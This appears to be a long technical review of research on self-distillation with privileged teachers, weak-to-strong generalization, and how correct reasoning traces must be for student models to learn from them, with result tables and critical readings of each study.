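If a teacher with the solution improves the student, the solution may not be the cause. Qwen3 models can deliberate at length before answering, in "thinking" mode, or answer more directly with thinking switched off. Zhao and colleagues had a teacher in thinking mode score attempts that the student had written with thinking switched off. Their teacher therefore differed from the student in its mode as well as in having the solution.

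Qiu and Agarwal removed the solution from what the teacher saw and kept everything else the same. After 100 steps, they tested the students with thinking switched off. Students whose teacher saw only the problem outscored students whose teacher also saw the solution by 1.4 points at 1.7B parameters, 15.2 at 4B and 8.6 at 8B, although the 1.4-point difference could be chance. At step 20, the students of the informed teacher had been ahead by one to two points. With thinking switched on at test, the differences were small and neither group was consistently ahead. Qiu and Agarwal suggest that much of the gain comes from carrying the model's thinking habits over into its direct answers, and call this "reasoning arbitrage".

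Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, varied what the teacher saw while keeping the thinking modes fixed. Each of their 5,319 problems has six versions of the reference, all with the same answer. The table shows how much a 1.7B student improved after 100 steps when tested with thinking on.

| What the teacher saw | Average length in tokens | Gain in points |
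|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the problem | 0 | +1.8 |
| The answer to a different problem | 13 | +1.7 |
| The answer | 13 | +2.4 |
| The central method and the answer | 76 | +2.2 |
| Ordered steps and the answer | 284 | +2.8 |
| A polished solution | 526 | +3.1 |
| A narrative summary and the answer | 841 | +2.5 |
| A complete trace | 4,916 | +2.4 |

More than half of the largest gain occurred without any reference. The polished solution added 1.3 points (95% interval 0.2 to 2.4), which is not statistically significant after correcting for comparisons among six versions. A wrong answer did almost no harm, which is reassuring if the answer key has errors but also suggests that the student learned little from the answer.

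For SmolLM3-3B, a model from a different family, the complete trace gave a clearer gain of 2.0 points at step 50. But when the same students had to answer directly, the one whose teacher saw the trace scored 10.6 points lower than the one whose teacher saw only the problem. By step 100, all the SmolLM3 students that Zhang and colleagues compared had fallen below their starting point on the thinking test.

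These results help to interpret the popular remedy of showing the teacher less. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the full solution with the name of a useful method, a description of the problem that committed to no method, or just the problem's category. These hints averaged 18 to 39 tokens, against 657 for the solution, and left out the answer. The 8B student's average best score was 68.2% with the named method and 66.7% with the full solution. The 4B student did best with the description, scoring 64.8% against 63.4% with the full solution. The 1.7B student did best with the full solution.

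Tian and colleagues suggest that a full solution can tie the teacher to one derivation, while a hint leaves it free to follow the student's approach. They may be right, and the gains for descriptions and categories at 4B and 8B held up on average over three runs. But a bare answer also came within 0.2 points of the full solution at both sizes. If the solution contributes little, even a hint that gives only a category could easily match it.

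Hints can matter more when the teacher is a different, stronger model. Robert and Qader report a comparison by Yu and colleagues in that setting, scored on exam questions. A student scored 63.0% when its teacher saw nothing extra, 59.5% when the teacher saw only the final answer, and 71.3% when the teacher saw step-by-step hints but had to carry out the steps itself.

### Why students may stop writing "wait"

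In the keystroke example, the informed teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 0.01, while the student gives it 0.20. Robert and Qader describe work by Shen and colleagues, who showed that the training signal at a token has a simple form:

$$\log\frac{p(y_n\mid x,y^\star,y_{<n})}{p(y_n\mid x,y_{<n})}$$

This is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the solution. It is positive when the solution makes the token more likely and negative when it makes the token less likely. In the example, it is about +2.0 for "So" and −3.0 for "Wait". A model that is given the solution has little need to hesitate or backtrack, so "wait" and "maybe" tend to get negative values throughout the attempt. The student still needs such words because it has to search for the answer.

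This may explain why the method affects models differently. Kaur and colleagues, whose results Robert and Qader also summarize, found that privileged information lowered the accuracy of thinking models by up to 17% in relative terms but helped instruction-tuned models, which answer more directly. Thinking models depend on long deliberation, so training that shortens it can hurt them more than models that rarely deliberate. A full demonstration gave the best results when answers had to be short, but the effect reversed as the length limit rose.

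Zhang and colleagues reproduced the contrast within a single model by keeping the teacher, problems and references the same and changing only how the student wrote its training attempts. At step 50, training on short, direct attempts had improved the model's performance, while training on long thinking attempts had worsened it. The long attempts also ran past the 1,024 tokens that the teacher scored, so the training covered only their opening.

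Their measurements cast doubt on the explanation, though. The informed teacher discouraged "wait", "but" and "check" in both kinds of attempt, including the kind that led to gains. When they relaxed the training signal on these words, the student used them about as often as before. The loss of expressions of doubt may be a symptom of the damage to thinking models rather than its main cause.

According to Robert and Qader, Shen and colleagues' remedy is to reverse the update, moving the student away from the teacher's probabilities so that it explores more. Purified OPSD, a separate method, reduces the part of the signal that comes only from having seen the solution and keeps the target close to the original model's behavior on the problem alone. Qiu and Agarwal tested Purified OPSD with thinking switched on for both teacher and student. Without the solution, the two would have started out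 identical and training would have changed nothing, so any gain had to depend on the solution. After 100 steps, students trained with Purified OPSD scored 0.7 to 1.9 points higher than at the start, while students trained by the standard method scored 1.9 to 3.6 points lower. These small gains are evidence that a model can learn something from a solution that only its copy has seen.

Self-distillation can also make a model's solutions less varied, even as its average accuracy rises. Robert and Qader cite an experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which self-distillation raised an 8B model's accuracy on single attempts from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was correct from 83.6% to 78.5%. The teacher's demonstrations were correct solutions drawn at random from the student's own attempts, so they mostly showed the approach that the student already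 used most often. Correct but rare approaches were seldom demonstrated and became rarer. Robert and Qader conclude that demonstrations need to be varied as well as correct, which is hard to arrange for a problem that the student has solved only once.

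## Students that surpass the weaker model whose reasoning they copy

The informed teachers had a correct solution to work from, or feedback on the student's attempt. A weak teacher has only its own attempts, many of them wrong. If 30% of the teacher's answers are wrong, a student that learns to reproduce all its teacher's answers will also be wrong 30% of the time. But students trained on a weaker model's output often do better than that model, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization.

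### Labels from a weaker model

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set up the standard experiment at OpenAI. They were thinking of a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves, and they used a small model as a stand-in for the people. They first trained the small model on a task with correct labels. It then labeled new examples, and a larger model trained on those labels. Another copy of the larger model trained on correct labels, to show how well it could do with good supervision. They call this score the ceiling and measure success by the performance gap recovered:

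$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. Burns and colleagues turned 22 language datasets into questions with two possible answers. On these, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the teacher was tiny, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the teacher was close to them in size and almost nothing when it was very small, and larger students recovered less from a given teacher. The third task was reward modeling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot responses a person will prefer. Companies use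 such predictions to train their assistants, so this task was the closest to the problem that motivated the work. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on it and almost never more than 20%.

The students copied some of the teacher's mistakes. They agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right, which is impossible unless they also agreed with some of its errors. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered 15 points more of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to memorize them.

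Burns and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's own confident predictions, even where they contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term slightly hurt performance when the student was small. Training through a series of intermediate-sized models, each teaching the next, helped in chess but brought little improvement on the language tasks and none on reward modeling. Burns and colleagues also warn that their students were pretrained on a great deal of competent human writing, so the labels may only have brought out what the students had already learned.

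### Mistakes that are hard to copy

Suppose a weak model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and mislabels one review that closely resembles many it labels correctly. To copy the mistake, the student has to treat this review differently from the similar ones. This is hard if the student's internal representations already place similar reviews close together, so such a student will tend to give the right label instead.

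Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turn this intuition into a bound on the student's error. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, restate it. For a student that always gives neighbouring examples the same answer, and under some further conditions, it reduces to

$$\text{student's error}\le d+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

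where $\alpha$ is the teacher's error rate, $d$ is how often the student disagrees with the teacher, and $c$ measures how well the teacher's mistakes are connected to similar examples that it labels correctly. If $c$ is zero, the bound is $d+\alpha$, which holds for any student and promises no improvement. With a teacher that is wrong 20% of the time, a $c$ of 0.8 and 15% disagreement, the student's error is at most 11%. If the mistakes lie together, far from any correct label, $c$ is small and the guarantee disappears. A second bound covers examples on which the teacher was too unsure to give a label. The student can get these right too if they are similar enough to the labeled ones.

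A student can also improve on its teacher by smoothing out noise. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies this in linear regression, where a penalty on large coefficients keeps a model from fitting noise in its data. The best penalty for the teacher is $\sigma^2\gamma$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\gamma$ is the number of coefficients per training example. If the variance is 1 and there are two examples per coefficient, the best penalty is 0.5. A teacher with a smaller penalty has learned some of the noise, and a student with a suitable penalty can remove part of it. If the teacher's penalty in this example is 0.5 or more, a student of the same kind cannot beat it.

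Moniri and Hassani describe two further ways a student can surpass even a well-tuned teacher. First, the student's penalty may suit the task better than the teacher's. Second, the task may have an easy part specific to it and a hard part shared with many other tasks. The student can then learn from the teacher which task to do, by learning the easy part. For the hard part, it keeps the ability it gained in pretraining, which the teacher lacks.

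### Ten steps that are each right 95% of the time

These theories concern a single prediction. A trace contains many, so a teacher can be right at nearly every step and still reach a wrong answer much of the time. Suppose a weak teacher solves problems that take ten steps. It gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that a whole trace is correct is

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

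At every step, the right continuation is far more common in the teacher's traces than any wrong one. A student that learns the teacher's probabilities exactly and samples its steps from them will match the teacher and be right 60% of the time. If it picks the most likely step each time, it will always be right. This could hold even with a much worse teacher. If the teacher got each step right only 40% of the time, with its errors spread over many different wrong steps, about one in 10,000 of its ten-step traces would be fully correct. The right step would still be the most common one, so a student that had learned each step as a general rule could combine ten of them correctly.

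If the teacher's errors come only from random sampling, it can also eliminate them without a student by always picking its likeliest step. A student is more useful for errors that the teacher repeats on one problem but not on similar ones. For example, the teacher may always get a particular sum wrong because the numbers are awkwardly formatted, so asking it again won't help. The student sees the same kind of step done correctly in nearly all of hundreds of other problems, so it will treat the error as noise unless it learns the formatting quirk.

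The student does learn an error that the teacher makes on every problem of a kind. Suppose a teacher never converts feet to inches, the mistake that the smaller PaLM made in the wire problem, and one of the ten steps is such a conversion. The wrong step is then the most common one in the traces, so the student gets every such problem wrong, and more traces only reinforce the error. Discarding traces with wrong answers would remove the error but leave the student no examples of the conversion, so it would have to rely on its pretraining. This filtering would also require an answer key.

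A student that sees only the teacher's final answers has a noisier signal to learn from and no help finding the procedure. In the example, 40% of the answers are wrong, compared with 5% of the steps, and the student must work out the ten-step procedure itself. For parity, even a few wrong answers are thought to make that search infeasible.

### Bare answers and traces from the same weak teacher

Shi and colleagues compared training a larger student on a teacher's reasoning traces with training it on the teacher's bare answers. On GSM8K, the teacher scored 74.8% with traces and the student 75.2%. With bare answers, the teacher scored 14.6% and the student 13.6%. On MATH, the student trained on traces scored 27.2%, and its teacher scored 23.8%. The student trained on bare answers scored 11.4%, which Shi and colleagues report as worse than its teacher.

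This evidence is fairly weak. On GSM8K, the gain with traces is about five of the 1,319 test problems, and the loss with bare answers is about 13. The results table also contains mistakes. For bare answers on MATH, it gives the same teacher and ceiling scores as for GSM8K, and the recovery of −31.8% does not follow from them. The caption names DeepSeek's models, but the scores for traces match those the paper gives elsewhere for a Llama 3 8B teacher and 70B student. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size on MATH is unknown.

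Bare labels from a weak model can still be useful when the task doesn't need several steps. Shi and colleagues had a model with 1.8 billion parameters label the training data for SciQ, a set of science questions. That model scored 83.8%, and a student with 7 billion parameters that learned from its labels scored 87.3%.

Most of the researchers' work concerns how to choose good traces without an answer key. They have the teacher answer each question ten times and keep the question only if enough of the answers agree. The table shows the results for the Llama 3 student.

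| What the student learned from | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| (The teacher's own score) | 74.8% | 23.8% |
| All of the teacher's traces | 75.2% | 27.2% |
| Questions with at least 70% agreement | 80.3% | 34.4% |
| Questions with 100% agreement | 78.2% | 22.6% |
| Filtered traces plus a trained student's answers | 81.5% | 35.2% |
| Correct solutions | 80.4% | 33.2% |

With moderate filtering, the student did as well as it did when trained on correct solutions. Strict filtering on MATH left it below its teacher, probably because a weak teacher gives consistent answers mainly on easy questions. As the threshold rose, the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. To recover the hard questions, Shi and colleagues had the student from the first round answer the discarded ones, kept the answers it gave consistently, and trained a fresh copy of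 the student on both sets. The thresholds in the table are those with the best test scores, so the top figures somewhat overstate performance.

Like treating the most common answer as correct, filtering by agreement does not remove mistakes that the teacher makes every time.

### A 1.5B teacher and a 7B student

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, tested teachers that were much smaller than their students. All the models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The teacher wrote one reasoning trace for each of the harder training problems in MATH, always choosing its most likely next token, and the student learned to imitate the traces. On 500 test problems from MATH, a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters scored 59.0%, and a student with 7 billion parameters that specialized in mathematics scored 60.2% before this training. After training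 on only the teacher's traces that ended in the right answer, the student scored 79.0%. Reinforcement learning from checked answers brought the same student to 80.2%.

Yuan and colleagues summarize this as a recovery of 94%, using the formula of Burns and colleagues with the reinforcement-learned student as the ceiling:

$$\frac{79.0-59.0}{80.2-59.0}=\frac{20.0}{21.2}\approx 94\%$$

The formula measures progress from the teacher's score, not from the student's own starting point. This makes no difference here because the two were almost equal, but it makes a large difference with a 0.5B teacher that scored 32.2%. A student that learned from all of this teacher's traces fell from 60.2% to 52.0%, yet the formula gives a recovery of 41% because 52.0% is far above 32.2%. Measured from the student's own start, the recovery was −41%. The formula also becomes unstable when the teacher is nearly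 as good as the ceiling. A 32B student beat its 14B teacher by three points on MATH and got a recovery of 187.5%, because the gap between the teacher and the ceiling was only 1.6 points.

The next table shows how much it mattered whether the traces reached the right answer. The scores are averages over MATH, three other sets of mathematics problems and GPQA, the graduate-level science questions.

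| Student and teacher | Before training | All traces | Only correct answers | Only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B student, 1.5B teacher | 30.7% | 45.6% | 50.8% | 43.8% |
| 14B student, 7B teacher | 35.9% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 50.3% |
| 32B student, 14B teacher | 38.9% | 58.7% | 59.8% | 55.9% |

According to the paper's text, traces with wrong answers worked even better than the full set for the 7B student, but in the table they scored 43.8%, below the full set's 45.6%. For the 14B student, the wrong traces were ahead by 0.26 points, but one of the tests, the 2023 AMC (an American school competition), has only 40 problems, and a single problem changes the average by half a point. Correct traces gave the best average for all three students.

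The 7B student improved by 13 points without seeing one correct final answer, which is about two thirds of what it gained from correct traces. The ten-step example may explain why. That teacher's failed traces contain only about 1.2 wrong steps on average, so nearly nine steps out of ten are right, and the right step is still the most likely one at every point.

Yuan and colleagues print a weak teacher's solution that is mostly correct but reaches the wrong answer. The problem comes down to finding the last digit of $2^{10}+3^{10}+\dots+11^{10}$. The teacher sets up the sum correctly and finds the last digit of each of the ten terms. It gets nine right but gives 0 for $5^{10}$ instead of 5, so its final answer is 0 instead of 5. Before training, the student had wrongly set the problem up as finding the last digit of $3^{10}$ and answered 9. After training on a weak teacher's traces, it set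 up the problem as the teacher did and got the arithmetic right. This is one hand-picked case, and other experiments with damaged traces show that a student can also learn things from wrong traces that don't depend on whether the steps are correct.

Part of what the student learns from the weaker model may be how to present an answer. Before training, the 7B student scored 14.1% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, so some of the improvement in its average score probably came from learning to finish in the expected format.

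When trained on the 1.5B teacher's correct traces, the 7B student scored slightly lower than with reinforcement learning on MATH and on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems (39.3% against 42.4%). It scored higher on Minerva, a set of undergraduate questions (39.7% against 38.2%), and solved two more problems on the AMC. Yuan and colleagues report that imitation took a twenty-fifth of the training time. The traces also improved the student more than LIMO, a collection of high-quality solutions, which brought it to 70.4% on MATH.

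But the supervision still relied on correct answers. The weak teachers had been trained with reinforcement learning on MATH, using an answer key, before they wrote any traces. Yuan and colleagues then used the key again to remove traces with wrong answers. The experiment shows that checked answers can train a small model with little compute and that a larger model can then benefit from its traces. Someone with a weak model but no answer key could not repeat the experiment.

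### Solving well and teaching well

The earlier training of the teachers mattered more than their size. Yuan and colleagues also trained the 7B student on traces from a 32B model that had not gone through reinforcement learning. This model scored 42.5% on the AMC, compared with 27.5% for the 1.5B teacher. Yet the student scored 40.0% after learning from the larger model, the same as before training, and 52.5% after learning from the smaller one. On MATH, the student scored 67.2% with the larger teacher and 71.2% with the smaller one. Cetin and colleagues had similarly found that, of their two 7B teachers, the one trained to explain produced much better students than the one trained to solve.

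Two 2026 papers train models specifically to teach. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text that the student has written. The 4B teacher was stronger than its 1.7B student, so this is not weak supervision. The teacher was less accurate when continuing the student's unfinished attempt than when starting afresh. The researchers therefore cut off student attempts at various points and used reinforcement learning to train the teacher to continue from there to the right answer, without deleting or rewriting the student's text. They trained another copy of the teacher with ordinary reinforcement learning on whole problems.

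The table shows accuracy averaged over eight sets of mathematics problems. In some runs, the teacher also briefly took over the student's attempt during training. It did so when its most likely next word was one like "wait" and the student's five most likely next words included no such word.

| The teacher's extra training | Teacher alone | Teacher continuing the student's attempts | Student, no takeovers | Student, with takeovers |
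|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 53.7% | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Solving whole problems | 61.6% | 54.2% | 39.4% | 45.4% |
| Continuing the student's attempts | 60.2% | 56.7% | 41.3% | 47.7% |

Practising solving problems raised one teacher's own solving score by 3.8 points but did not improve its students. Another teacher practised continuing students' attempts, with rewards still based on an answer key. It was slightly worse at solving than the first teacher, but its students improved by about two points. Over three repetitions with takeovers, they averaged 47.4%, against 45.2% for students of the teacher that had practised solving. The second teacher also helped a 0.6B student whose attempts it had never practised on.

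In *Allspark*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a weak model to help a stronger one. Two copies of Qwen3-1.7B took turns writing pieces of one reasoning trace, and the second copy gave the final answer. Only the first copy was trained, and its reward depended on whether the second copy's answer was right, so its reasoning was valuable if the second copy could use it well. After training, they replaced the second copy with a stronger model that had never worked with the first copy.

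With the 4B version of Qwen3 as the partner, the results on 128 mathematics questions and 128 logic questions were as follows.

| Who takes turns with the 4B model | Mathematics | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 96.9% | 81.2% |
| Untrained 1.7B model | 93.0% | 79.7% |
| 1.7B model trained to solve problems | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| 1.7B model trained to help | 96.1% | 82.8% |

The model trained to solve problems was a worse partner in mathematics than an untrained one, by about four questions. The model trained to help had no clear effect on the 4B model's score, which changed by one question in mathematics and two in logic. Liang and colleagues had also used these questions to choose which version of the helper to keep.

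A larger experiment gave more encouraging results. The helper was Inkling-Small, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, and the test was 96 tasks from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. Inkling, a larger model in the same family, scored at most 78.1% alone and 81.6% with help. Among models from other companies, Kimi K2.6 improved by 11.5 points and Nemotron 3 Ultra by 5.2 to 17.7 points. Some of the gain for these two may come from a difference in procedure. With the helper, the procedure ended their reasoning after a set length and asked for an answer, while alone they had to finish by themselves.

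The stronger model learns nothing in *Allspark*. It stays as it was and needs the helper beside it at every test. Liang and colleagues also describe recent methods that do train the stronger model, but on what the weak model learned and not on what it writes. One of them, by Feng and colleagues, compares the weak model's probabilities before and after reinforcement learning and rewards the student's own attempts by

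$$\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_{\text{before}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

If reinforcement learning raised the weak model's probability for a token from 0.2 to 0.4, the student gets a reward of about 0.69 for writing it. If the weak model makes an error with probability 0.3 both before and after, the reward for that error is zero, so the student isn't trained to copy it. This removes even systematic errors that the weak model had before reinforcement learning, but errors it acquired during that training would still pass to the student.

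## Which parts of an explanation have to be correct

Yuan and colleagues' 7B student gained 13 points by copying traces that all ended in wrong answers. A trace can have other defects besides a wrong final answer. In one GSM8K problem, Chelsea divides 24 kilos of sugar equally among four bags, then one bag tears and loses half of its sugar. The question is how much sugar remains, and the answer is 21 kilos. The first trace below is based on one by Gemma-2-27B-IT, an open model from Google. The others are invented.

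| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer after mostly sound steps | Each bag holds 6 kilos. The torn bag loses 3 and keeps 3. The other three bags hold 3 each, so 12 kilos remain. |
| False step before a right answer | There are eight bags, so each holds 3 kilos. Chelsea loses one whole bag, so 21 kilos remain. |
| Trace from another problem | Roger started with five balls. Two cans of three make six. Five and six make eleven. So 21 kilos remain. |
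| Sound trace in an unfamiliar style | 24 − ½(24 ÷ 4) = 21 |

An answer key would reject only the first trace, although most of its steps are right.

### Wrong answers after mostly sound steps

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemma-2-27B-IT write 64 solutions to each training problem and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They then trained smaller models on the solutions with right answers, those with wrong answers, or solutions written by people. The second column shows how each model did before this training, with four worked examples in its prompt. Countdown has no human solutions.

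| Student and task | Untrained | Human solutions | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 25% | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39% | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 17% | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 19% | 19% | 22% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-2B, countdown | 6% | – | 36% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, countdown | 16% | – | 38% | 21% |

On GSM8K, training on traces with wrong answers worked as well as training on traces with right ones, and much better than training on human solutions. The comparison is imperfect because the wrong answers came from 594 problems that the teacher sometimes missed, while the right ones came from a random sample of those it could solve. On MATH, Gemma-2-2B solved only ten more of the 500 test problems when trained on traces than when trained on human solutions. The scores are the highest reached at any point in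 training, which can exaggerate small differences.

Chandra and colleagues read ten of the teacher's traces with right answers and ten with wrong answers. Four of the ten with right answers had faulty reasoning, while six of the ten with wrong answers had only minor problems, so sorting by the final answer did little to separate good reasoning from bad. The final answer mattered more in countdown, because a trace that misses the target never shows a combination that works, whereas a mistake in a word problem can leave the method intact. In one countdown trace, the target was 57 and the numbers were 50, 42, 63 and 86, but the final attempt was 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which is 31.

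They also had the teacher write traces that were wrong throughout, to find out how much bad reasoning a student can tolerate. In one, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the question is how many are needed for 4 gallons. The trace multiplies by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and gets 9.26 lemons instead of 3. They mixed such traces with ones that had right answers and trained Gemma-2-2B on MATH.

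| Share of traces that were wrong throughout | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 23% | 18% | 14% | 12% | 8% |

The untrained student solved 12% without examples in its prompt, so training only on nonsense was worse than no training. Training on ordinary traces with wrong answers brought it to 19%, and those traces must have helped largely through their sound steps. Chandra and colleagues also cite Havrilla and Iyer (2024), who found that language models can learn from data with many isolated errors but are harmed by even a few errors that corrupt all the later steps.

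### False steps before a right answer

In one of Gemma-2-27B-IT's traces, a pupil has to choose four courses out of six, including English and at least one of algebra and geometry. There are nine ways to do this. The trace counts each of the three choices with both algebra and geometry three times, misses the other six, and still gets nine.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, used a program to plant errors in GSM8K solutions and trained OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on the results. They took six types of error from the model's own failed attempts, such as using the wrong operator or forgetting a step. The program put an error into the first or last equation and recalculated everything after it. Some training sets had the wrong steps and the resulting wrong answer, some had the wrong steps followed by the right answer, and some had the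 right steps with only the answer changed.

The student solved 43.6% of problems after training on correct solutions, and an average of 13.8% when every solution was corrupt. A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right. An error in the first equation did more harm than one in the last, as expected if errors that spread are worse than isolated ones. Solutions with right steps but a wrong answer did the most harm, and those with wrong steps but the right answer did the least.

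The test scored only final answers, so this result is weak evidence that the steps matter less than the answer. A student that learned to write perfect steps and then a wrong number would score zero. The restored answers are also an artificial version of this defect, because they don't follow from the steps before them, whereas the nine programmes follow from the faulty count.

### Traces from another problem

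In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The trace was a log of A\*, a standard search algorithm, listing the cells the search considered and their estimated costs. In one version of the data, the researchers shuffled the logs among the mazes, so each maze kept its own correct path but came with the log from a different maze. Each transformer had about 380 million parameters and trained on 500,000 mazes. The table shows how often each one found a legal path to the goal, even if it was not the shortest.

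| Training mazes | Test mazes | Path only | Correct log | Another maze's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same type | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Without loops | Cave-like | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Same type | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Cave-like | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

Models trained on the irrelevant logs did as well as those trained on the correct ones on loop-free mazes and much better elsewhere. In a smaller experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the logs. Accuracy first fell as the share of swapped logs grew, then recovered, and with all of them swapped it was at least as high as with none swapped. They conclude that whether the logs are consistent matters more than whether they are meaningful.

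Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on such results to argue that people should not read a model's intermediate tokens as reasoning. They speculate that the tokens help the model fit its output to the solutions.

A later experiment, by a team that includes two of the same researchers, gives less support to the idea that any consistent trace will do. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained student transformers with 124 million parameters from scratch on generated word problems of up to 15 operations. In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, each manatee has 18 organs of one kind and 21 of another, and the student must find the number of organs in each marsh. Each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23, so 18 + 21 gives 16, and 21 × 16 gives 14. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

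| Trace in training | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 21% of tokens scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 29% of tokens scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| 45% of tokens scrambled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Another problem's trace | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

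Students with irrelevant traces scored 82%, lower than the 88% scored by students with no traces. Most of the test problems in that column were short. The students with irrelevant traces solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, which a network can probably work out in a single pass, but only a fifth of those with 15 operations.

Puduppully and colleagues suggest why the mazes gave a different result. An unfamiliar maze has a new layout but still fits the same grid, whereas a harder word problem needs more calculations in sequence. The search logs are also often thousands of tokens long, which may have given the maze students room for hidden computation, as blank positions did for Huang and colleagues' student. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

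### Sound traces in an unfamiliar style

Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B-IT reword the human solutions to MATH without changing the mathematics. Gemma-2-2B scored 20% after learning from the reworded solutions, compared with 17% after learning from the originals. Gemma-2-9B improved from 30% to 37%, which was also higher than its score after learning from the teacher's own correct answers. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, rewording raised the scores of three student models by 5 to 18 points.

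They explain the gains by saying that a student learns more easily from text that resembles its own. But the rewording hardly made the text more predictable, since perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, fell only from 3.996 to 3.873. In the example they print, the reworded solution also includes the closing sentence that the prompt asks for and the human solution lacks, so some of the improvement may come from learning how to present the answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already solved 53% of MATH, did about as well with human solutions (56%) as with traces from a 14B model of its own family (55%).

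*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) kept the answers fixed and replaced only the reasoning traces. Since some AI companies hide their models' full reasoning, Wang trained a Qwen model to write a trace for a given answer in the style of Qwen models. Wang also trained a second model to distinguish these traces from genuine ones, then trained the first to write traces that the second would classify as genuine. The student was Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and every training set used the same 5,000 prompts from coding sessions. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are sets of Python problems. TraceInversion is an earlier method for writing traces to fit known answers.

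| Source of the answers | Source of the traces | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | 64.6% | 52.4% |
| Fable 5 | Qwen-style writer | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| GPT-6.1-SOL | TraceInversion | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| GPT-6.1-SOL | Qwen-style writer | 59.1% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 47.0% | 24.6% |

With Fable 5's answers, the Qwen-style traces led to six more solved problems out of 164 on HumanEval+ and 27 more out of 378 on MBPP+. Each figure comes from one training run, and scores varied a lot within a run. For example, the student trained on Fable 5's own traces went from 66% on HumanEval+ to 34% and back to 65%. The lead on MBPP+ is more convincing because it held at all five checkpoints.

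The gaps of more than 50 points with GPT-6.1-SOL's answers probably reflect differences in output more than in reasoning. The student trained on TraceInversion's traces reached 42.6% on MBPP+ before it collapsed to 6.6%, and Wang found loops and pointless repetition in its output. The student with Qwen-style traces solved one HumanEval+ problem at the first checkpoint and 97 at the last. On multiple-choice questions that needed no trace, all five students scored within 1.6 points of one another. These figures suggest that the students kept their knowledge but often failed to produce a usable program. A score for the untrained model or a count of unfinished programs would help settle this, but Wang gives neither.

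A familiar style is also not enough, since Qwen3.8-Max's genuine traces produced a worse student than Fable 5's did. Wang, who is promoting a service that supplies Qwen-style traces, acknowledges that the comparisons don't separate style from other differences between the methods.

### Reasoning, structure or familiar text

Traces might help because the student learns the reasoning in them, because their length and structure are useful in themselves, or because they make the training data resemble the student's own text.

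The clearest evidence that familiarity is not the whole explanation comes from the traces that were wrong throughout. Before training, they were about as predictable to Gemma-2-2B as the teacher's traces with right answers, and much more predictable than human solutions. But training on them brought the model to 8%, while training on the traces with right answers brought it to 23%. The reworded solutions and Wang's first comparison suggest that wording matters when the reasoning stays the same, but the reliable gains from wording are mostly a few points.

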